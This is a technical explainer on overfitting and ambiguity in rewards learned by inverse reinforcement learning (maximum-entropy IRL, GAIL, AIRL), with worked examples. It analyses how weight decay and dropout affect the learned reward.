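# Overfitting of learned reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning, and whether weight decay and dropout reduce it

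## Learning a reward from demonstrations, and what overfitting means there

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function, a rule that scores what an agent does, that would explain recorded examples of good behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined the IRL problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Abbeel and Ng used the example of driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, since people drive well but would struggle to write down exactly how they trade one goal against another.

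An inferred reward can fit the recorded behaviour closely and still give poor guidance in situations the recordings do not cover. This kind of failure is called overfitting, and two common remedies that add little computation are weight decay and dropout. Both come from supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. It is not obvious that they do the same job for a reward function, for reasons that depend on how the reward is learned.

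### States, rewards and demonstrations

*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes a small task that illustrates the basic terms. A point moves on a flat plane and has to reach a goal at the centre. Its position is the *state*, and a short move is an *action*. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, so a wall in the way is part of the dynamics. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reward function* assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action. Here it could be minus the distance to the goal. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *return* of a path is the discounted sum of its rewards. With γ = 0.9, a path that passes through distances 3, 2, 1 and 0 has a return of −3 − 0.9 × 2 − 0.81 × 1 = −5.61. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with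 the highest expected return.

In the IRL version, the algorithm gets four recorded paths to the goal, the *demonstrations*, instead of the distance formula. It has to learn a reward function from them.

Behavioural cloning skips the reward and copies the policy, treating each demonstrated state as an input and the expert's action as the correct answer. Small errors then compound, because one wrong move takes the agent to a position where the training data are thinner and the next move is more likely to be wrong. A reward function should also transfer better than a copied policy. Ng and Russell, as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If somebody puts a wall across the demonstrated route, a policy that copies the old moves runs into it, but a reward that actually encodes distance to the goal can still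 be used to train a new policy.

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) question the need to learn a reward when imitation is the only aim. Many IRL algorithms repeatedly run reinforcement learning in an inner loop, which takes a lot of computation, and researchers often judge them only by how well the resulting agent imitates. Reuse is a better reason to learn a reward, but a reward that works only in situations the demonstrations covered loses most of its value.

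### Maximum-entropy IRL

Much of the evidence on overfitting concerns maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The method assumes that the expert is good but noisy. Write τ for a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) and R(τ) for the total reward that the current reward function assigns to it. The model gives τ the probability exp(R(τ)) / Z, where Z, the *partition function*, is the sum of exp(R) over every possible trajectory. A path slightly worse than the best one is therefore slightly less likely, and never impossible. As Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this lets the method treat an expert's lapses as random mistakes. The algorithm then adjusts the reward to make the demonstrations as likely as possible, which means minimising

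loss = −(mean of R(τ) over the demonstrations) + log Z.

The first term falls when the reward of the demonstrated paths rises. On its own it would be useless, because adding the same positive number to every reward would lower it. The second term rises with the reward of all paths, demonstrated or not, so it exactly cancels the effect of such an addition.

Suppose only three routes exist and the expert took route A. With a reward of 0 on each, the loss is log 3, about 1.10. Raising A's reward to 2 lowers the loss to −2 + log(e² + 2), about 0.24. Raising all three rewards to 2 brings it back to 1.10, because the loss depends only on how much A's reward differs from the rewards of the other two routes.

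The gradient has the same two-sided form, which Gleave and Toyer derive as the average gradient of the reward along the demonstrations minus its average along paths sampled from the model under the current reward. Each update raises the reward on the expert's paths and lowers it on the policy's paths. In a small discrete world, an algorithm can compute log Z exactly by dynamic programming. Szot and colleagues note that in larger worlds it has to estimate Z from samples of a policy trained on the current reward, so training alternates between improving the policy and updating the reward.

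(The simple formula holds for deterministic dynamics. Where chance plays a part it treats luck as something the agent can buy, and the model may then expect an agent to gamble on a shortcut with a 50% chance of disaster. The *causal* version of maximum-entropy IRL, the subject of Gleave and Toyer's primer, repairs this.)

How far such a reward can overfit depends on how flexible it is. Abbeel and Ng assumed a weighted sum of known features, which leaves only a few weights to estimate. Hand-picked features are not enough for harder problems. In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner (2015) argued that many problems of realistic size need a more general function approximator, and they used a neural network. In the three-route world, where each route's reward is a separate free parameter, the loss has no minimum. It is 0.013 when the reward on route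 A is 5 and less than 0.0001 when the reward is 10, and raising the reward further always lowers it. On the plane, a flexible enough network can approach the same kind of solution, with high rewards along four thin paths and low rewards everywhere else.

### Adversarial imitation, GAIL and AIRL

The other family replaces the partition function with a classifier. Ho and Ermon's method, known as GAIL, repeats a short cycle:

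1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions it visits.
2. Update a *discriminator*, a network that receives a state and an action and estimates whether the pair came from the expert or from the policy.
3. Update the policy so that the discriminator mistakes its behaviour for the expert's, then return to the first step.

Let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite convention, in which a high D marks the policy's data.) The policy's reward in GAIL is then −log(1 − D), so a pair with D = 0.8 earns 1.61 and one with D = 0.5 earns 0.69. This reward guides the policy towards the expert's behaviour during training. If training succeeds completely, the policy's behaviour matches the expert's, the discriminator can do no better than guess, and every pair earns 0.69. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) therefore argue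 in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the discriminator of a perfectly trained GAIL agent is unsuitable as a reward, because it gives every pair the same value.

Their alternative, AIRL, builds the discriminator so that a reward survives inside it:

D = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)).

Here f is a learned function of the state s and action a, and π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking that action, which the algorithm already knows. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. At the end of successful training, the classifier's output D is still 0.5 everywhere, but now f must equal log π, so f still ranks the actions. For example, f is −0.11 for an action that the expert takes 90% of the time and −2.30 for one that the expert takes 10% of the time.

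The learned function f ranks actions by what the expert would do in the training environment, so a change such as a moved wall can make the ranking worthless. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward g and a correction γh(s′) − h(s), where s′ is the next state, and keep only g. They recommend letting g depend on the state alone. g then equals the true reward up to a constant, provided that the true reward also depends only on the state and the dynamics meet certain conditions. The split was designed to address the ambiguity of IRL, not a shortage of demonstrations. Many rewards explain the same behaviour, and observing more of that behaviour doesn't determine which one is correct.

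The two families are more similar than they appear. Gleave and Toyer show that the discriminator's update points in the same direction as the maximum-entropy update if the problem is deterministic and undiscounted and f already has the form it should have at the optimum for some reward. They add that f is not guaranteed to have that form during training. A result about one family is therefore decent evidence about the other, but not proof.

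### Overfitting, weight decay and dropout

In supervised learning, a model *overfits* when it does well on its training examples but markedly worse on fresh examples from the same source, because it has learned chance features of the sample along with the general pattern. The usual check is to hold back some labelled data and measure the model's error on it. Ho and Ermon trained the behavioural-cloning agents that they compared with GAIL on 70% of the expert's state-action pairs, and stopped when the error on the other 30% no longer fell. A *regulariser* is any change to training meant to improve performance on fresh data rather than on the training set.

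Weight decay shrinks every weight w of a network a little at each step, before the usual gradient correction:

w becomes (1 − ηλ)w − η × (gradient of the loss).

The learning rate η sets the step size and λ sets the strength of the decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, a weight of 2 shrinks to 1.998 in one step, and to about 0.74 after a thousand steps if the gradient from the data is zero throughout. A weight stays large only if that gradient keeps offsetting the decay. For plain gradient descent, weight decay is the same as adding an L2 penalty, (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights, to the loss.

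Dropout multiplies a layer's values by a new random mask of zeros and ones at every training step, then scales up the remaining values so that the average stays the same. With a dropout rate of one half, hidden values of (2, 1, 4, 3) and a mask of (1, 0, 0, 1) give (4, 0, 0, 6). A network trained this way cannot rely on any single unit, because that unit may be set to zero at the next step. After training, the network runs without the mask.

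### What changes when the model is a reward

Ho and Ermon warn that with an unrestricted set of cost functions (a cost is a reward with the sign reversed), IRL "can easily overfit when provided a finite dataset". In a large environment, a handful of trajectories leaves most state-action pairs with a count of zero, and a learner that matched those counts exactly would have to avoid all of those pairs only because data are missing. Ho and Ermon therefore use a regulariser that penalises the values of the cost function, whereas weight decay penalises the weights that produce them. One particular choice of this penalty leads mathematically to GAIL's discriminator, so adversarial imitation already contains a regulariser before anyone adds weight decay or dropout.

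The supervised definition of overfitting also fits badly because the demonstrations carry no reward values, so there are no correct answers to hold out. One can hold out demonstrations and measure how likely the learned reward makes them, but if they start where the training demonstrations started, they test the same strip of the plane. The discriminator does have labels, expert or policy, and its accuracy on unseen pairs is easy to measure. However, the right accuracy depends on the policy. It should be high when the policy is poor and fall to 50% as the policy catches up with the expert.

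Half of the reward network's training data comes from the learner's own policy, whose behaviour is compared with the expert's. This half changes after every policy update. Early in training, the policy often strays from the demonstrated paths, so the reward network also trains on states away from them. Later, the policy stays close to those paths, and the reward updates are concentrated there too. Regularising the reward network changes the reward, which changes the policy and therefore the next batch of training data, whereas in supervised learning the dataset stays fixed while one tunes the regularisation strength λ.

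Rare errors can also matter more in a learned reward than in a supervised model. A supervised model doesn't choose its inputs, so a rare error has little effect on average. A policy, however, is trained to reach the states with the highest reward, including any where the reward is wrongly high. Suppose a learned reward for the plane is correct except on a patch covering a thousandth of the area, where the learned reward is +5 and the true reward is −5. Its average error is only 0.01. But with γ = 0.9, staying on the patch forever is worth 50 under the learned reward, while staying at the goal is worth 0, so a policy that finds the patch stays there.

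### Three different claims of success

A study that adds a regulariser to a reward network and reports an improvement may be claiming any of three things.

The most common claim is that the regulariser improves imitation during training, so that the policy trained alongside the reward ends up closer to the expert. Overfitting can harm this imitation. Fu and colleagues found that a discriminator that classifies whole trajectories "easily overfits and provides poor learning signal"; with 50 demonstrations, it has only 50 positive examples. The agent trained with it scored −671 on a simulated running task on which AIRL reached 1,840. But for imitation during training, the reward only has to be useful for the current policy. If the policy starts visiting states that the reward wrongly rates highly, the next discriminator update labels those visits as the policy's and lowers their reward.

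A *retraining test* removes this protection. The experimenter freezes the final learned reward, trains a new policy on it from scratch in the same environment, and scores that policy by the true reward. Early in training, the new policy explores states that the old one had long since stopped visiting. Because the reward is frozen, any errors the new policy finds in it are not corrected.

A *transfer test* also changes the start states, the goals or the dynamics. It comes closest to the purpose of learning a reward, but its results are the hardest to interpret. A reward may fail because there were too few demonstrations, or because no number of demonstrations in the old environment could have determined what to do in the new one.

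A learned reward can succeed on one of these and fail on another. Fu and colleagues trained a four-legged simulated "ant" to run, using two versions of AIRL. On imitation alone, which they compared to "testing on the training set", the version whose reward depended on state and action scored 1,239 and the state-only version scored 1,089. They also used rewards of both kinds to train new policies for an ant with two legs shrunk and disabled. There the state-action reward, which imitation scores alone would have favored, led to a score of −41, compared with 130 for the state-only reward and 316 for the true reward.

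## Why unlimited demonstrations would still leave the reward ambiguous

Overfitting is part of a learned reward's *estimation error*, which comes from having few demonstrations and shrinks as more are added. A learner given the expert's exact policy would have no estimation error, but the *ambiguity* of IRL would remain, so the learner could still fail a transfer test.

For example, an agent in a hallway can take the action "left" to enter room A or "right" to enter room B. It spends one step in the room, and then the episode ends. The true reward function gives 1 during the step in room B, so the expert tends to go right. A second reward function gives 1 for the action "right" and nothing for being in either room.

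Both rewards give the right-hand path a total of 1 and the left-hand path a total of 0. Under the maximum-entropy model, both therefore predict "right" with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73. They assign the same likelihood to every demonstration, so neither more training demonstrations nor a test on held-out ones can distinguish them. If somebody swaps the doors, the true reward is higher for going left, but the second reward is still higher for going right, which now leads to room A and a true reward of 0.

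### How many rewards fit

Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it can explain any behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention another degenerate solution, which gives any positive reward for the expert's action in each state and zero for the other actions. Maximum-entropy IRL rules out the constant reward, because its model predicts that an expert with that reward would act at random.

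Unlimited demonstrations don't rule out *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. A state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so the terms cancel in the discounted sum along a path. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ(start) remains, which no choice of action can affect. The correction γh(s′) − h(s) in AIRL has this form.

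Shaping turns one of the two-room rewards into the other. Let γ = 1, and let Φ be 1 in room B and 0 everywhere else. Shaping then adds 1 for entering B from the hallway and subtracts 1 from the step in B, which cancels the true reward there. The only reward left is 1 for going right. If the learner stored this shaped reward as a function of the next state, it would still be correct after the swap, because the bonus would follow room B to its new door. If the learner stores one number per state and action, the bonus stays attached to "right", which no longer leads to B after the swap.

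Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards fit a noisy expert whose policy π is fully known. They are the rewards of the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v(s′)),

where λ sets how noisy the expert is and v is any function of the state. Every choice of v gives exactly one reward, and v turns out to be the value that an agent with that reward would place on being in each state. The behaviour reveals how good an action is overall. It can't reveal how much of that comes from the immediate payment and how much from the prospects in the next state.

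Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. In a grid with 100 cells and 5 actions, a reward function has 500 values, one for each action in each cell. A policy has only 4 independent probabilities per cell, since the fifth follows from the others. Knowing the policy exactly therefore gives 400 constraints, which leaves 100 degrees of freedom in the reward no matter how many demonstrations are observed.

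For an expert who never errs the situation is worse. Metelli and colleagues characterised the *feasible reward set*, the set of all rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal, in 2021. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, restate the result as

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (expected V(s′)) + A(s, a),

where V is any function of the state, and A is 0 for the expert's actions and any number up to 0 for the others. With γ = 0.9, setting V = 10 and A = 0 everywhere gives back a constant reward of 1. In the grid, this set has 500 dimensions instead of 100. An expert's occasional lapses are useful because their frequency shows how much worse the other actions are, and a perfect expert only shows that they are no better.

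### What demonstrations under other dynamics add

If the expert demonstrates again after the swap, it tends to go left. Under the reward for "right", it would tend to go right, so the learner can discard that reward. Cao and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. If two noisily optimal experts share a reward but face sufficiently different dynamics or have sufficiently different discount factors, at most one reward fits both policies, up to an added constant that never affects a choice.

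*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition for "enough" in terms of shaping. Identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same shaped reward. The swapped doors fail this test because, under either arrangement, a potential of −5 in the hallway adds 5 to the reward for both hallway actions, which changes neither expert's choice. The swap therefore shows which room is better but not what leaving the hallway is worth. That would matter in a third building where the agent could also stay in the hallway.

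The theorem assumes exact knowledge of both policies. Cao and colleagues note that when the policies are estimated from data, the stability of the recovered reward depends on how well conditioned the system of equations is. If the two environments are nearly identical, they may identify the reward in theory, but small errors in the estimated policies then become large errors in the reward. A regulariser might help with these estimation errors.

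A restriction on the form of the reward can replace the second environment. Fu and colleagues' requirement that the reward depend only on the state rules out a reward for the action "right". But it would mislead the learner if the expert did care about the action, for example because the right-hand door is easier to open. Cao and colleagues analyse another restriction, a deadline. If the reward function stays the same over time and the learner knows the final reward, the expert's last choice reveals differences in immediate reward, and earlier choices can reveal the rest. This works only if the expert can reach every state by a common time and its actions lead to sufficiently varied paths.

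The number of environments a learner needs to identify a reward depends on which environments it may choose. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh separated *representational* ambiguity, such as a change of scale that alters no preference, from *experimental* ambiguity, which comes from watching the expert in too few environments. If the learner can watch the expert in any environment it likes, their algorithm identifies a reward on d states to within ε from a number of environments that grows only with log(d/ε). Few real learners have that freedom, and Amin and Singh also treat the case where the choice of environments is restricted.

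Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a more practical version, in which the learner has a fixed, finite list of dynamics and demonstrations are hard to obtain. They build on Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 finding that a reward learned under one set of dynamics transfers only to dynamics that depend on sufficiently similar parts of the reward. Their algorithm goes through the list in turn until its estimate is reliable, then selects the dynamics under which the expert's behaviour would be most informative about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In the two-room example, it would select the swapped doors rather than a second demonstration with the old ones.

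Their guarantee bounds the worst loss of true reward over all the dynamics on the list. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is inversely proportional to the total number of demonstrations, and it does not grow with the length of the list as long as the warm-up uses at most half the budget. For dynamics outside the list, the bound has an extra term that measures how much the new dynamics depend on parts of the reward that no dynamics on the list could reveal. More demonstrations cannot reduce this term, however many are added. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is noisily optimal with a known noise level.

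The experiments used small random worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. After 100 demonstrations spread over ten dissimilar dynamics, Villin and colleagues measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics:

| Method | Worst loss on unseen dynamics |
|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 0.126 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 0.136 |
| Each of the ten dynamics in turn | 0.196 |
| Behavioural cloning, one set of dynamics | 0.200 |
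| IRL, one set of dynamics | 0.244 |
| GAIL, one set of dynamics | 0.961 |

In this test, IRL from a single environment transferred worse than copying the policy, and a learned reward had an advantage only when the demonstrations came from several environments. GAIL's result fits the argument that its discriminator contains no reusable reward once training succeeds. Actively choosing among the ten dynamics did not help when they all provided the same information.

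In a second test, with 100 mazes, active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The active method often picked unsolvable mazes, where the expert could not reach any goal and wandered at random. This showed that the ordinary cells were all worth the same. The variant without a warm-up did best in both tests, but the guarantee covers only the variant with one. All the worlds were small enough to solve without approximation, so the results provide little evidence about neural reward networks.

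### When the environment cannot change

Often the environment can't be changed. For a learner with one environment and no further information, Lazzati and Metelli propose averaging over the feasible set of rewards. A policy that is optimal for this average reward, or *centroid*, also has the smallest average loss over the rewards in the set. Because the feasible set is unbounded, they average over a bounded part of it, chosen so that every deterministic policy the expert might have shown carries equal weight. Simply capping the size of each reward value doesn't achieve this.

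For an expert who never errs, the centroid assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's action in each state the expert visits and 0 to any other action there. For a maximum-entropy expert, the centroid is log π(a | s), which AIRL's f approaches at the end of successful training. If the assumed model of the expert is right, planning with the centroid in the original environment produces a policy that is also optimal for the true reward.

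The centroid is also easy to estimate. For a deterministic expert, log(n/δ)/p demonstrations recover it exactly with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of states the expert visits and p is the chance that a demonstration includes the rarest of them. Each demonstration must last at least as many steps as the environment has states. With 20 visited states, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.1, about 60 demonstrations are enough. But even with no estimation error, the centroid in the two-room example assigns a reward of 1 to "right" in the hallway, and an agent that maximizes it still goes to room A after the swap.

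Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same behaviour on a larger scale. They reversed the four arrow actions in a 10-by-10 grid, so that "left" moved the agent right. The policy planned on the centroid favoured the expert's old actions in the cells the expert had visited. Averaging is a reasonable way to act under ambiguity and is optimal on average for their choice of weights, but it adds no information about which reward is true.

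Adding demonstrators in the same environment can narrow the set of possible rewards, even if none of them is good. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes an upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. The learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its bound. Another demonstrator never enlarges this set, and it is certain to shrink the set if its bound is smaller than the share of time it spends on new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already covered. For example, if earlier demonstrators covered 30 pairs and a new one spends 30% of its time on other pairs, a bound below 0.01 guarantees that the set shrinks (on a scale where all the reward values add up to 1).

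Kim and colleagues give two guarantees for how closely the surviving set approaches the feasible set of a truly optimal expert. The first depends on how close some mixture of the demonstrators comes to optimal behaviour. The second does not need a near-optimal demonstrator, but it requires every seriously wrong reward to violate at least one demonstrator's bound, and this works only if the bounds are fairly tight.

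They tested the second case in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method. It dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550 with a maximum-entropy baseline, because the baseline fitted one reward to the pooled mistakes.

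Someone has to set the bounds, and a bound that is too strict can exclude the true reward. Constant rewards also satisfy every bound, so Kim and colleagues add a further criterion, such as preferring rewards that separate the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy. Their target is still a feasible set that contains both two-room rewards, so even recovering it perfectly would not determine what the learner should do after the swap.

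### Simplicity and irrational experts

Regularisation favours simpler models, but this doesn't necessarily identify the true reward. In the two-room example, an L2 penalty narrows the choice, but only by dividing the reward between the action and the room. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue much more generally that a preference for simplicity can't identify the true reward when the learner doesn't know how rational the expert is.

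They describe an agent as a pair: a reward, and a *planner* that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its biases. Observation reveals only the policy, and any reward whatever can produce that policy when combined with a suitable planner. For an expert who goes right, three degenerate pairs are easy to write down:

- a planner that goes right regardless of the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
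- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a payment of 1 for "right";
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a penalty of 1 for "right".

A preference for simplicity doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A short program can obtain the policy from any pair that fits, including the simplest, by running the planner on the reward. Another short program can build each degenerate pair from the policy. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

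Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back also takes only a few extra symbols. An agent that wants to reach B and plans well is therefore about as simple as one that wants to avoid B and plans as badly as possible. Both go to B even when the dynamics change, so demonstrations under other dynamics can't distinguish them. A machine that optimised the reversed reward would do the worst thing available.

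The argument assumes a programming language in which these operations are short, which is plausible for ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair for a human is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, citing the variety of human biases and people's disagreements about what counts as rational. If the conjecture is wrong, the true pair may be among the simplest, but its sign-reversed counterpart will be too.

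Separating the pairs requires an assumption about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann reach this conclusion and call such assumptions *normative*, because no observation of behaviour can establish them. They point out that people constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so people must share some normative assumptions. Maximum-entropy IRL makes a strong one, that the expert is rational apart from random noise. This excludes the indifferent and perverse planners but leaves the narrower ambiguity that Cao and colleagues described, which demonstrations under other dynamics can reduce.

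People's mistakes are often systematic, however, so noisy rationality is false of them. An expert who turns right out of habit will sometimes walk into room A after the swap. Under the noisy-rational model, this counts as evidence that the expert likes room A or likes turning right, and more demonstrations of the habit strengthen the wrong conclusion. Kim and colleagues make a weaker assumption, which limits how much a demonstrator loses without specifying how it errs. Villin and colleagues keep the noisy-rational model and show that their transfer guarantees still hold when it is wrong, with an additional error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal under that model.

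## What weight decay, dropout and other penalties do to a reward in theory

A simple example has one state, two actions, and an expert who is rational apart from random noise. The expert took the first action in all five demonstrations. The reward gap d is the first action's reward minus the second's. The maximum-entropy model gives the first action a probability of σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is 0.5 when the gap is 0 and approaches 1 as the gap grows. The five demonstrations contribute a loss of −5 log σ(d), with slope −5(1 − σ(d)). This slope is negative for every gap, so training widens the gap forever, as it did for route A in the three-route world.

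This is purely estimation error. Suppose the expert takes the first action 90% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of log 9, or 2.20. Five demonstrations will all show the first action with probability 0.9⁵, about 59%, so an unregularised learner will end up with an infinite gap more often than not. More data would fix this, because the expert will eventually take the second action, after which the best-fitting gap is finite and tends towards 2.20.

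An L2 penalty fixes it without more data. Adding (λ/2)d² to the loss moves the minimum to the point where

5(1 − σ(d)) = λd.

With λ = 1, d is 1.18, which gives the first action a probability of 76%. If the expert had taken the first action in 50 out of 50 demonstrations, d would be 2.82 (94%), and with 500 out of 500 it would be 4.67 (99%). Adding demonstrations increases their share of the loss while the penalty stays the same, so the penalty matters most when data are scarce.

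For the 90% expert, a gap of 1.18 is too small, and λ = 0.23 would have given the correct gap. An expert who takes the first action only 60% of the time has a true gap of 0.41. This expert would still take it five times out of five with probability 8%, and 1.18 would then be too large. The best λ therefore depends on how strong the expert's preferences are likely to be. In Bayesian terms, the penalty corresponds to a prior on the gap. Up to a constant, exp(−(λ/2)d²) is a Gaussian density with mean 0 and variance 1/λ, so the penalised solution is the most probable gap under that prior, given the data. With λ = 1, the prior gives a 95% probability that the expert takes the first action between 12% and 88% of the time, a range that just excludes the 90% expert.

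### Matching the expert approximately

The same calculation works for any reward that is a weighted sum of features. Write the reward of a trajectory as w · f(τ), where f(τ) adds up the features along the path and w holds the weights. The gradient of the maximum-entropy loss is then the policy's average features minus the expert's. An L2 penalty adds λw to the gradient, and at the minimum the total must be zero, so

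(expert's average features) − (learned policy's average features) = λw.

Without the penalty, the learned policy reproduces the demonstrated averages exactly. With it, the policy misses them by exactly λw. In the one-state example the only feature is "took the first action". The expert's average is 1, the learned policy's is 0.76, and the difference of 0.24 is 1.18/5. (The 5 appears because the loss there was a sum over demonstrations, while here it is an average.)

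A small mismatch with the demonstrated averages does little harm, because those averages are only estimates. A feature that occurs in half of all the expert's trajectories will typically occur in 43% to 57% of a sample of 50. A learner that matches the sample exactly also fits its weights to this sampling error.

Ho and Ermon proved a more general version, in which ψ can be any convex penalty on the cost function. Running IRL with the penalty ψ and then reinforcement learning on the result gives the policy that minimises

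ψ*(policy's visits − expert's visits) − (policy's entropy).

"Visits" are the discounted frequencies of each state-action pair, and ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ, so a stricter penalty on rewards gives a more lenient penalty on mismatches. If ψ is constant, the visits must match exactly. If ψ is an L2 penalty of strength λ, ψ* is the squared mismatch divided by 2λ. If ψ limits the weights of a linear reward to a Euclidean norm of at most 1, as Abbeel and Ng did, ψ* is the Euclidean distance between the two sets of feature averages.

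Ho and Ermon note that if the limit on the reward is so strict that no allowed cost function explains the expert's behaviour, the learner is not guaranteed to imitate the expert. On the simulated ant, the two methods they tested with linear cost functions produced policies consistently worse than choosing actions at random.

### Features that always coincide

Demonstrations in the two-room hallway always pair the feature "action right", with weight a, with the feature "arrives in B", with weight b. The fit to the demonstrations therefore depends only on the sum a + b. If the best-fitting sum is 1, the true reward (a = 0, b = 1) fits as well as the reward for turning right (a = 1, b = 0) and everything between them. Weight decay selects the equal split, a = b = 0.5, because its penalty is proportional to a² + b², which is 0.5 there and 1 for either of the other two rewards.

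After somebody swaps the doors, going right earns 0.5 for the action and going left earns 0.5 for arriving in B, so an agent that maximises the learned reward has no reason to prefer either direction. This is better than always walking into room A, but the penalty only compromises between the two hypotheses and contains no information about which is true. The condition for the minimum is the same for both weights, so they stay equal however many times the expert goes right.

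The split is equal only because both features use the same scale. If a programmer records "arrives in B" as 2 instead of 1, the demonstrations fix a + 2b, and the smallest weights that make this 1 are a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. Arriving in B is then worth 0.8 and turning right 0.2, so the learned reward correctly favours the left-hand door after the swap. If the programmer had doubled the other feature instead, the reward would favour the wrong door by the same margin. In a linear model, weight decay therefore breaks ties between explanations according to the units of the features. A designer who has good reason to think that rooms matter more than actions can use this deliberately, but that assumption then comes from the designer rather than the demonstrations.

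Weight decay is more useful once the data contain a little of the missing information. Suppose the expert goes to B five times with the old doors and once with the swapped doors. The old layout gives information about a + b and the new one about b − a. Without a penalty, both quantities would grow without limit. With λ = 1 the solution is a = 0.48 and b = 1.15, so after the swap the learner predicts "left" with a probability of 66%. The single demonstration with swapped doors raised this probability from 50%, and the penalty kept it from approaching 100%.

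### Dropout as a scaled L2 penalty

Dropout has no explicit penalty term, but one can be derived for simple models. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) analyses dropout on the input features of generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. The maximum-entropy model of a choice between two actions is a logistic regression on the difference between the actions' features, so the paper's result applies directly to the hallway.

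Because dropout scales up the features it keeps, dropping each one with probability δ leaves the average score of each example unchanged, but it makes the score noisy. The logistic loss curves upwards, so noise raises its average. Averaged over all masks, the loss equals the ordinary loss plus a positive extra term that depends on the features and weights but not on the labels. For moderate noise, Wager and colleagues approximate this term as

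½ × δ/(1 − δ) × (sum over examples i and features j of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢⱼ² wⱼ²),

where pᵢ is the model's predicted probability for example i, xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in that example and wⱼ is its weight. It is an L2 penalty in which each squared weight has its own multiplier. In linear regression the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) disappears, the formula is exact, and dropout is the same as an L2 penalty applied after bringing all features to a common scale.

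In the hallway, both features have the value 1 in every demonstration, and pᵢ depends only on a + b. For any given sum, the dropout penalty is therefore smallest when a = b, and the learned reward is again indifferent after the swap. Changing the units doesn't help this time, because doubling a feature halves the weight it needs, so xᵢⱼ²wⱼ² stays the same and each feature still contributes half the reward. Dropout discourages relying on a single feature, which is usually an advantage but is a drawback here because relying on one would have been correct.

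The two regularisers differ more in their effect on estimation error. In the one-state world with "took the first action" as the only feature, a dropout rate of one half deletes the feature in half of the training steps, making the gap 0 whatever the weight. In the other half the gap is 2d. If the expert took the first action five times out of five, a larger d always lowers the loss, so dropout doesn't stop the gap from growing without limit. This is because pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) in the formula shrinks towards zero faster than the squared weight grows. Wager and colleagues describe this as an advantage for confident predictions.

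If the expert took the first action four times out of five, the unregularised gap is log 4, or 1.39, and dropout halves it to 0.69. In this one-feature model, dropout would also halve the gap for 400 times out of 500, because the dropout penalty is a sum over examples and grows with the data. The effect of weight decay with a fixed λ fades as demonstrations accumulate. Redundant features weaken dropout's effect. With a hundred copies of the same feature, the masks nearly average out and the shrinkage almost disappears.

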